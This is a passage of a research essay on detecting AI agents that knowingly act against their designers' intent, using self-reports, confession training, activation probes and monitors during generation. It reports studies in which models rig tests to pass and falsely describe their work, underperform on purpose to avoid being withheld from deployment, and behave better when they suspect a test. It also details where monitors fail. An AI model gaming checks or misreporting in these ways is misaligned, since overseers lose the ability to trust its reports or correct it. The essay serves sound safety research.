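Asking a model what it thinks the task is, before asking whether it succeeded, would expose many of these mistakes. A tripwire could then compare the stated task with the designers' record of what they meant.

### Before and after acting

A self-report depends heavily on when someone asks for it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) first gave seven models written dilemmas about work, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that all the results look good. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas.

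The researchers then set the models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to ignore punctuation and capital letters when recognizing palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the work would be accepted when all the tests passed. Although its answers to the dilemmas had given no indication that it would, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 runs by changing its program to satisfy the faulty test.

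Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. Two language models read the transcripts and judged that in 97% of these runs the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. Only 30% of the final reports explained the contradiction clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it in none of its 120, and in 64 of them its report stated or implied that the code followed the specification.

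The 97% figure may overstate how often the models knew what the designers wanted, because a model can see that two documents disagree without knowing which one the designers care about, and the prompt was unclear on this. When Ozer and Nti told the models in an added sentence that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. A more cautious figure is 34%, the share of cheating runs in which the agent, in its reasoning, called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. This may be an underestimate, since two of the models provide only summaries of their reasoning.

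This sentence had a much larger effect than METR's instructions to o3, perhaps because it gave the agents an acceptable way to finish the task, while METR had mostly told o3 what not to do. The models are also more than a year newer than o3, which may explain some of the difference.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models directly after they had acted. In its tests, models search for a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems, within stated limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models, each over 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.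 Even when they acknowledged an action, they often said the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

AISI asked whether the models had done anything suspicious or prohibited, while METR asked o3 about the user's intention. A tripwire should use METR's question, because a model might honestly deny breaking a rule while knowing that nobody wanted the result. The best time to ask is when the agent has a plan but has not carried it out. Before it has a plan, the question is hypothetical, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers show that answers to hypothetical questions tell us little. Asking after the agent has acted may be too late to prevent harm.

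However, asking during the work can give the model an incentive to answer dishonestly. Prasad and colleagues had agents label each of their experiments as valid, invalid or unsure, and told them never to keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents cheated in 40 of 71 with this requirement and in 35 of 63 without it. An agent whose best-scoring experiment was invalid would have had to discard it if it labelled it honestly. A tripwire creates the same incentive, because answering "no" stops the plan and the objective therefore favours answering "yes".

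### Rewarding only honesty

OpenAI has tried to remove that pressure during training. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists everything the answer should have achieved, including goals the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer met each one and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

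A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get another by admitting it.

The judge usually doesn't know whether the model complied, so the model could try to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is normally easier. It imagines a programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking well enough to pass. Faking it earns the higher expected reward. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But the model can show how it faked the solution, which is easy for the judge to verify. If the judge accepts that confession more than half the time, confessing earns a higher expected reward than denying.

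The argument is convincing for blatant cheating, when the model has clear evidence to offer, but weaker for subtle faults that the judge would rarely find unaided. Suppose the judge notices an omission only 1% of the time, but misunderstands and penalizes an honest explanation 5% of the time. The model then scores higher on average by leaving the fault out. Designers could offset this by rewarding serious admissions more heavily, though that might encourage the model to exaggerate.

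OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. In one example, a user wanted a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the judge became worse at noticing that the main answers broke the rule. The model nevertheless confessed more often, although the same judge scored its confessions, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply.

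This is good evidence that a judge doesn't have to be very capable to encourage honesty. But a wrong word count is easy to check once someone points it out, so the experiment doesn't cover subtle faults that a model might be rewarded for hiding. In OpenAI's paraphrase of the chef example, the model writes that it tried to alternate the counts and failed. It mentions its annotations but doesn't quite admit that they were misleading. That would be enough for a tripwire, which only has to detect that the answer missed its target, since investigators can look into the motive.

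Confessions also worked when the model wrote its main answer without any visible reasoning. This is useful because AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

A tripwire could discourage honest confessions if, during training, confessing shuts the model down and loses it the reward for its main answer. Designers would have to keep the shutdown from affecting that reward while they train the confessions. OpenAI attached no penalty to confessing, so its results don't show whether a model would stay honest after learning that a confession will stop its work.

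### Reading the 4.4% figure

OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of only 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It is tempting to read this as meaning that the model hides 4.4% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI defines it as the probability that the model misbehaves *and* doesn't confess, out of all runs. A tripwire's miss rate is the share of misbehaving runs that it fails to catch:

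share missed = P(misbehaves and doesn't confess) / P(misbehaves)

The result depends on how often the model misbehaves. In 1,000 runs, a probability of 4.4% means 44 unconfessed cases:

| Misbehaving runs | Unconfessed | Share missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 | 44 | 5.5% |
| 400 | 44 | 11% |
| 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 44 | 44 | 100% |

The upper rows are more plausible because OpenAI chose tests that provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that the model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves. But the average could still include a test on which the model rarely misbehaves and almost never admits it when it does.

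The distinction matters more as models improve. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra gaming the system in just 0.8% of the firm's test scenarios. A figure calculated OpenAI's way on those scenarios could not exceed 0.8%, even if the model never confessed.

OpenAI found that almost all the cases where the model didn't confess involved confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A tripwire for conflict shouldn't be faulted for missing these cases, because the model didn't knowingly go against what was wanted.

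### What confessions leave out

Barak and colleagues emphasize that confessions report misbehaviour after it happens and don't prevent it. This is soon enough for some work. If a coding agent edits a copy of the program, engineers can wait for its confession before deploying the changes. A confession after the model had put someone on a dopamine drip would come too late, so the tripwire would need a confession about the plan. OpenAI trained its model to report on finished answers, and the skill may not transfer to predicting what a plan will do.

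Barak and colleagues warn that a confession may also omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even if the model answers every question honestly. The list of objectives helps, since the model writes it and has to consider implied goals. But the model will not check whether it met an objective that it left off the list.

One of their tests shows that an admission can be incomplete. The model saw a warning that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform deliberately. After confession training, it did worse on this test than before. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it was trying to stay below the threshold. A tripwire for intentional underperformance would miss these cases, but one for any failed objective might catch them.

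In most of the other tests, training made the model more likely to name the specific objective it had failed to meet, instead of answering that it was unsure, as it often had before. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model seldom reported failures that hadn't occurred.

Other kinds of training can make self-reports worse. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and found that training them not to confess made them admit to these behaviours less often. Such a model may still represent the truth internally, and reading its activations might reveal it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that a Llama model trained on synthetic documents judged reward-hacking outputs more favourably than the original model did, even when the researchers attributed the outputs to a different AI. This training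 seems to have changed the model's judgment itself, so even an honest answer would be of little use.

Some models are poor at answering questions about their own objectives and behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to Llama-3.3-70B, and found its answers unreliable both before and after it was trained to have a known hidden objective.

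*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the main model works. Designers could then make the reporter as suspicious as they like without affecting the main model's behaviour, which removes one reason to compromise on honesty. The reporter still relies on the main model's understanding of what people want.

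### The newest models

The latest models cheat less often, but their reports aren't necessarily more trustworthy. In November 2026, peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first, peralice thought the automated graders had wrongly flagged some of these cases, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the descriptions were false. The model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its programs, and the differences materially changed what the programs did.

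On one task, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls all of it very tentative. But if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, designers can't assume that its self-reports will be as honest in ordinary use as they are in tests. They should also check the reports against the work. Comparing Fable 5.2's stated numbers with its code would have exposed the false descriptions without anyone having to decide whether it meant to deceive.

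## Reading the conflict from a model's internal activity

A model can misreport its work, as Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes did, but it has to compute an answer before writing it. If that computation includes an estimate of whether the designers would accept a plan, a tripwire could read the estimate directly instead of relying on the model's report. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a neural network's internal activations.

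### How a probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small openly available model, has 28 layers, with 3,584 activations per token at each one. Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They run the model on many examples and save the activations at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token before the model answers.
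2. They label each example, for instance as a plan the designers would accept or one they would reject.
3. They look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two labels.
4. They test the pattern on examples they left out of step 3.

The simplest method for step 3 is a difference of means. If h is the list of activations for one example, then:

v = (average h for rejected plans) − (average h for accepted plans)

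score(h) = v · h / ‖v‖

The product v · h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A plan scores high if its activations resemble those of the rejected plans. Another common method, logistic regression, learns a weight for every activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Step 4 is essential because 3,584 adjustable weights can separate a few hundred examples perfectly even when the labels are random.

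Researchers usually report the test result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two rigged programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The rigged program scores higher in three of the four rigged-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to choose the score at which a tripwire fires.

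### What a model represents and what it does

Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) built a probe for medical triage, the task of separating urgent cases from routine ones. Physicians had judged 144 of 400 case descriptions to be hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers about these cases identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), but the probe, applied to the model's activations, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

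The real gap is probably much smaller than these figures imply. The program that searched the answers for urgent phrases missed advice worded in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version counted 72.9% of the hazards as caught by the model. The original two figures also measure different things, since 45.1% is a detection rate at one threshold and an AUROC covers every threshold.

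The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were hazards. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be reading the model's own judgment. Physicians supplied the labels, so the probe may have detected symptoms that worry physicians rather than a conclusion the model had drawn. Likewise, a probe for the acceptance estimate could detect features that designers dislike, but the tripwire requires the model's belief about what they dislike. Designers could check this by testing the probe on plans where the model wrongly predicts their reaction. If the probe reads the model's belief, its output should match the wrong prediction.

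Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the information. They computed the direction separating hazards the model had caught from hazards it had missed, and added this direction to its activations as it wrote. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but turning up the 20 most relevant ones corrected none of the misses.

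These failures are a problem for anyone trying to repair a model by editing its activations. They matter less for a tripwire, which can stop the model without correcting its behavior. Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which the probe acts as an independent monitor and sends suspicious cases to a person.

### The PRIME study

The closest anyone has come to measuring both sides of the conflict is a June 2026 study of reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a coding model through training to see what it learned before it began to hack. They call the capability they measured PRIME, after the initials of the title, and divide it into three components:

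| Component | Question about a submitted program |
|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Does it do the intended task? |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited grader accept it? |
| Exploit reasoning | How could it pass the grader while failing the task? |

For a program that rigs its own tests, the answer to the first question should be no and the answer to the second should be yes. Those answers would show that the model can distinguish what the designers wanted from what earns the reward.

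Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. The reward was the share of tests the program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test run early with a code that signals success, or tamper with a file that controls the tests. A complete test suite measured whether the program worked, but its results didn't affect the reward. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and below 10% on the complete one.

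They measured the three components in the model's written reasoning, in its answers to direct questions, and in its activations. Two other language models rated the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5. For the direct questions, every saved version of the model assessed the same set of programs, so any change in the answers had to come from a change in the model. Each version saw the tasks and programs but no test results.

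The components appeared in order, and all of them came before sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations:

| | Training step, activations | Training step, direct questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 | 164 |

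The early date for correctness, step 27, marks only when the model began to give definite judgments, because the rating scale gives high scores to clear and specific assessments whether or not they are right. A model that confidently explained why a hack was a valid solution could score 5. At step 40, the model still defended most hacks as correct.

The joint score is a stricter measure, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers rate at least 4 on all three components. The model therefore has to identify how the program could pass while failing the task. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The size of the lead depends partly on the cutoffs, though Beigi and colleagues report the same order of events for nearby cutoffs.

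In a better test, the joint score predicted hacking that engineers watching only the current hack rate would have missed. Some saved versions of the model with high scores hacked less than 5% of the time, but their hack rate reached 37% twenty steps later. Versions with low scores that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

The score also correlated with harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, accounting for 77% of the variation between saved versions of the model. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts of hacking, because the score and the harmful answers both rise during training.

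About 32.7% of the exploit mechanisms that the model recognized under direct questioning were missing from its written reasoning. The model may have concealed them, or it may have worked out some of them only when asked. The direct question asks whether there is "a concrete mechanism" by which the program could pass the grader and fail the task, which is a strong hint to look for one. In either case, a tripwire that read only the reasoning would have missed these mechanisms.

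### The directions behind the score

Beigi and colleagues saved the model's activations at the end of each direct question, before the answer. For each property, they computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for answers that scored 4 or 5 and for those that scored 0 or 1. On held-out cases, the AUROC was 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. It fell slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, on a type of exploit they had left out when computing the directions.

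This probe's labels came from the model's own answers, so it comes closer to reading a belief than the medical probe does. But it learns to predict what the model will say when asked, so if the model's answers were systematically dishonest, the probe could learn the dishonest answers.

The activation signal appeared a few steps before the direct answers did, but nobody monitoring the original run could have used it as an early warning at step 22. The researchers computed the directions from the model at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, and then applied them to earlier versions. Engineers might be able to reuse directions from a previous run, but the study didn't test this.

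To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, Beigi and colleagues removed them from the activations while the model worked:

h′ = h − α (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along v. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy on tasks without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also produced more programs that failed, and fewer that passed the incomplete suite by partly solving the problem. The directions seem to be involved in satisfying the grader by legitimate means as well as by hacking.

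### Why the score stayed high after the hacking stopped

At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. One copy's reward was the results of the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its joint score stayed at about 0.73.

This makes sense because correct rewards remove the incentive to hack but don't penalize a model for recognizing a hack. A programmer who can tell whether code works will also write better code. The score also depended on what the model could recognize rather than what it chose to do, because the researchers measured it by asking the model to explain a fixed set of hacks.

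A copy trained on random rewards did lose the capability. Its score fell from 0.74 to roughly 0.15 in 70 steps, perhaps because assessing programs no longer helped it get rewards, or because random rewards had damaged its skills more generally.

When Beigi and colleagues gave the reformed copy its exploitable reward again, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The persistent score is a plausible reason, but this copy had also practised hacking before its reform. The experiment has no comparison model with the same practice and a low score, so it can't separate the effect of remembering how to hack from the effect of understanding why a hack works.

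A tripwire that fired on a high joint score would keep shutting down the reformed model, which hacked only 3% of the time. The score may measure the ability to see a gap between reward and intent, whether or not the model exploits the gap. On such a measure, a human security reviewer would also score highly. Among models of different sizes and families, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less often than the main Qwen model, which scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. Only the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had both a low score and a low hacking rate.

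The score is more useful as a warning during training, when engineers can close loopholes before the model exploits them. They would have to close all of them, because when Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the third. Its exploit reasoning about the third rose 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed.

A shutdown check would have to read these components for the program the agent is about to submit. There is a real conflict if the agent represents that program as failing the task and an honest alternative as better, but still submits the failing program. The PRIME probes don't show whether this check would work, because Beigi and colleagues avoided reading activations while the model was writing its solutions. They didn't want a probe that only detected whichever exploit the model was using.

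### Monitors that run while the model writes

Several groups have built such detectors, which can stop a model before it finishes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) gave each of three small models two alternative sets of add-on weights, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. For each token, a sparse autoencoder converted the model's activations into a set of features, with only a few active at a time. Logistic regression then estimated the probability that the token came from the hacking version, and the monitor flagged a response if the average probability exceeded 0.5.

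The researchers tested the monitor on model versions that were not used to develop it, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that samples only one stage would work on some models but not others.

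Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the labels are a problem because they identify which version of the model wrote a response, and the hacking version may sometimes behave honestly. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognize a model's training history rather than hacking. A tripwire that relied on it could shut down a model because of how it was trained, even when it was behaving honestly.

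Jiang and colleagues instead labelled what Qwen3-8B did in 173,561 attempts at programming problems. An attempt counted as a shortcut if the model tampered with tests or hard-coded the expected outputs, even if the attempt still failed. This definition suits a tripwire, because an agent that deletes a test and still fails has disregarded its task as much as one that succeeds. The monitor combined activations with simple features of the finished files and added only 8 milliseconds. Its average AUROC was 0.997 when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

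That number is very weak evidence that the detector can identify conflict, however. The model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts under neutral instructions, so the researchers used prompts that invited them. In one prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to make the tests report success, by any means necessary. A model that obeys this prompt may believe it is doing what its users want. The detector also worked without the permissive wording, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00, so it appears to detect shortcuts whether or not they are permitted. It would be good at detecting forbidden behaviour, but it could not distinguish a model that was disobeying its instructions from one that was following them.

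### Preparing a monitor before the behaviour appears

All these monitors were trained on models that already took shortcuts. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built theirs using GPT-OSS-20B before it had learned to hack. A separate language model wrote three kinds of example, in which a programmer uses an exploit, considers one but solves the problem honestly, or never thinks of one. The researchers fed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its activations, so it never had to use an exploit itself.

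Their monitor compresses the activations so far into a short summary. They trained it to predict its own next summary and to give a high score where the text adopts or carries out an exploit. They then froze it and applied it to a later version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. In 553 responses, it caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to hacking, including one that committed to an exploit but ended before the model wrote any code.

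The examples in which a model considers an exploit and rejects it address the weakness in the PRIME score, because they teach the monitor to distinguish recognizing a loophole from using it. The instructions also described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, so a hack made despite those instructions is much better evidence of conflict than one made under *HACKTRACE*'s permissive prompts.

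The monitor's AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995, but this overstates how well it recognizes a decision to hack. The researchers excluded passages that merely considered hacking, which are the easiest to mistake for such a decision. The monitor also depends on somebody anticipating the problem, as does a written record of the designers' intent.

### When a task is going badly

Another approach is to look for the circumstances that lead a model to cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak. The difference in average activations between the two sets of stories gave a "going badly" direction. The data contained no examples of hacking.

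The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In runs that ended in a cheat, the reading along this direction rose over the ten turns before the cheat, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It barely changed in the other runs. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77.

No fixed level separated the runs with cheating from those without, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A simple threshold would therefore stop many honest agents that were struggling, and the change within a run is more informative. The reading also dropped to 0.8% by the end of the cheating runs but stayed high in the honest ones, so checking only the end of a run would be misleading.

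Subtracting the direction from the activations reduced cheating from 97% to 39% on one task. Subtracting twice as much eliminated it, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. The subtraction had removed the model's ability to recognize failure along with its tendency to cheat. Losing that ability would also defeat any tripwire that relies on the model's assessment of its own work.

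In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction didn't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed without cheating. Even in Qwen, it tracks something closer to pressure than to conflict. An agent can be under pressure without planning anything its designers would reject, and the happiness machine could proceed with its drip when nothing was going wrong. The direction might help determine when a tripwire should run more resource-intensive checks, but it can't replace them.

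### A direct measure of belief and action

One October 2026 study has a formula very similar to the conflict score. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated its beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key. The researchers then inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They define the gap R for a chosen move a as:

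R = max over moves a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here g is the inferred value of the situation a move leads to, and E is the average over the agent's estimated beliefs. R is zero if the agent picks the best move according to these inferred values and estimated beliefs. R averaged 0.467 when the agent had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

Both R and the conflict score subtract the value of the chosen option from the value of the best one, but they measure nearly opposite failures. R is high when an agent acts against its own apparent preferences. A coding agent that wants a perfect test score and rigs the tests to get one has an R of zero, although its conflict score is 0.88. To turn R into a conflict score, engineers would have to replace g with the agent's estimate of what its designers would accept, but the beliefs in this study are about positions and doors, not people.

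The inferred values were also crude. They predicted the agent's move in unfamiliar situations 29.2% of the time without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues say they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's true values. If researchers can't recover a model's objective well this way in a grid with 39 open squares, they are unlikely to do so for an agent with internet access.

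### Reading the objective

No probe can yet determine in general what a model optimizes, and the nearest attempts recover something narrower. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lists of two to four programming subtasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, whose output represents the next subtask. A second run of the same model could correctly put this output into words more than 90% of the time, using the output from three tokens before the subtask's code began.

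This method does read a goal, but only the goal of the next step. When the researchers replaced what a larger set of these heads read from the prompt, the model switched to a different subtask about 94% of the time. The model apparently kept looking up its goal in the instructions. An objective learned in training may not appear in the instructions, in which case the model could not look it up there. On 39 tasks where the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples, the method identified the rule only 36.2% of the time.

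In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to list the instructions represented in a model's activations, including hidden ones planted by an attacker. It scored 0.754 on a scale that rewards correct items and penalizes invented ones, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. But a model can represent an instruction without following it. If the prompt says not to edit the tests, that rule may appear on the list while the agent is editing them. Gressel and colleagues describe their work as a first step toward finding which instructions steer the model.

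Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity that tracks whether the model thinks its current approach will work, with an AUROC above 0.95 in a guessing game with new rules. A model's expectation of success doesn't show what it is trying to achieve, because an honest agent and one that is rigging the result could both be confident, for different reasons.

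The plan the agent selects is therefore still the best evidence of its objective available to a tripwire. A probe could supply only the acceptance estimates, and the probe would have to be accurate for plans the agent considers and drops as well as for the one it carries out.

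## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Some of a tripwire's acceptance estimates will be wrong, however it obtains them, and the threshold on the conflict score determines whether missed conflicts or false alarms are more common. The coding agent that rigs its test comparison scores 0.88, and the one that makes a reasonable repair to a damaged database scores 0.05. Any threshold between these scores handles both cases correctly, but many real scores will also lie between them. Lowering the threshold catches more real conflicts but also stops more agents that were doing what their designers wanted, and raising it does the opposite.

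The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a needless shutdown and M the cost of letting a real conflict continue. If the probability of a real conflict is p, letting the agent continue costs p × M on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × F. Stopping is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a needless shutdown wastes $20 of an engineer's time and a rigged test costs $1,980 to find and repair later, the tripwire should fire whenever p is above 1%. For the happiness machine, M is so large that almost any suspicion justifies stopping.

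Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for this trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Auto mode is a feature of the company's coding agent in which a language model approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. The fast first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which reasons before it answers, reconsiders the actions the first stage flagged. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones, although both miss rates come from a sample of 52 dangerous actions.

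Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. Using the first stage alone would catch about 10 more of them and block about 8,100 more harmless actions. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least roughly 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might be that bad for some actions, so one agent may need different thresholds for different actions. Auto mode skips the check when the agent edits files inside its own project, since people can review those edits later.

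### Why most alarms may be false

A conflict score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of a real conflict, because that chance also depends on how common real conflicts are. In 2025, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a suite of tasks called HCAST. Some of these runs may not have involved a conflict, since o3 sometimes said its cheating was wanted, and METR may have missed others. As an illustration, though, take 100,000 runs, 0.7% of them with a real conflict, and a check that detects 95% of conflicts and raises false alarms in 5% of the other runs:

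| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 665 | 4,965 | 5,630 |
| No alarm | 35 | 94,335 | 94,370 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Only about 12% of the alarms (665 of 5,630) come from runs with a conflict. The check correctly classifies 95% of both conflict runs and harmless runs, but there are 142 harmless runs for every conflict run, so the 5% of harmless runs it misclassifies produce most of the alarms.

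Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, another METR suite, or about 30% of runs. At that rate, 89% of the same check's alarms would be real.

Published figures for monitors can therefore mislead. *StepShield* (2026) describes a language-model judge much like the check in the example, with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms, and calculates that 60% of its alarms are real, assuming that 8.1% of agents go wrong. If 0.7% went wrong, about 11% of its alarms would be real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of its detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. It warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

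The same paper and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) both recommend choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. A team that can review 500 false alarms per 100,000 runs needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. This method is practical because designers can set the threshold from harmless runs alone, without knowing how common conflicts are. But it ignores how much harm a missed conflict could do, so a company with too few reviewers would set a high threshold however dangerous its agents were.

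Some checks can't meet such a limit at any useful threshold. As noted in the misuse benchmark, if 3% of harmless runs get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag all of those runs. A self-report has this problem because it can only be "yes" or "no". If an honest model answers "no" 3% of the time, adjusting the threshold won't bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.5%.

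A tripwire can still be worth having when most of its alarms are false. The example has about 7.5 false alarms for each real one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if an unstopped conflict does more harm than 7.5 needless shutdowns.

### Adding a second check

Designers could add a second, equally accurate check and shut the agent down only when both fire. If the two make their errors independently, the second check confirms 95% of the 665 real alarms but only 5% of the 4,965 false ones. That leaves 632 real alarms and 248 false ones, so about 72% are real. Detection falls from 95% to about 90%, because a miss by either check now prevents the shutdown.

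Almost all of this gain comes from the assumption of independence:

| Second check | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 665 | 4,965 | 12% |
| Independent of the first | 632 | 248 | 72% |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 632 | 2,483 | 20% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 665 | 4,965 | 12% |

Two checks on the same agent can easily share errors. If the coding agent has a false belief about what its designers object to, its self-report and a probe on its activations will raise the same false alarms, so their agreement is very weak evidence of a real conflict.

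Raghav (2026) tried combining checks in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One AI agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal the secret. Before each step, a probe estimated whether the first agent was about to leak. At a threshold that would stop about one in twenty of the runs without a leak, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaking runs in time. Raghav then required a second detector, which read the same conversation as text, to agree. With the same limit on false alarms, the best pairing caught 9. The numbers are small, but they show no sign of the gain that independent checks would bring.

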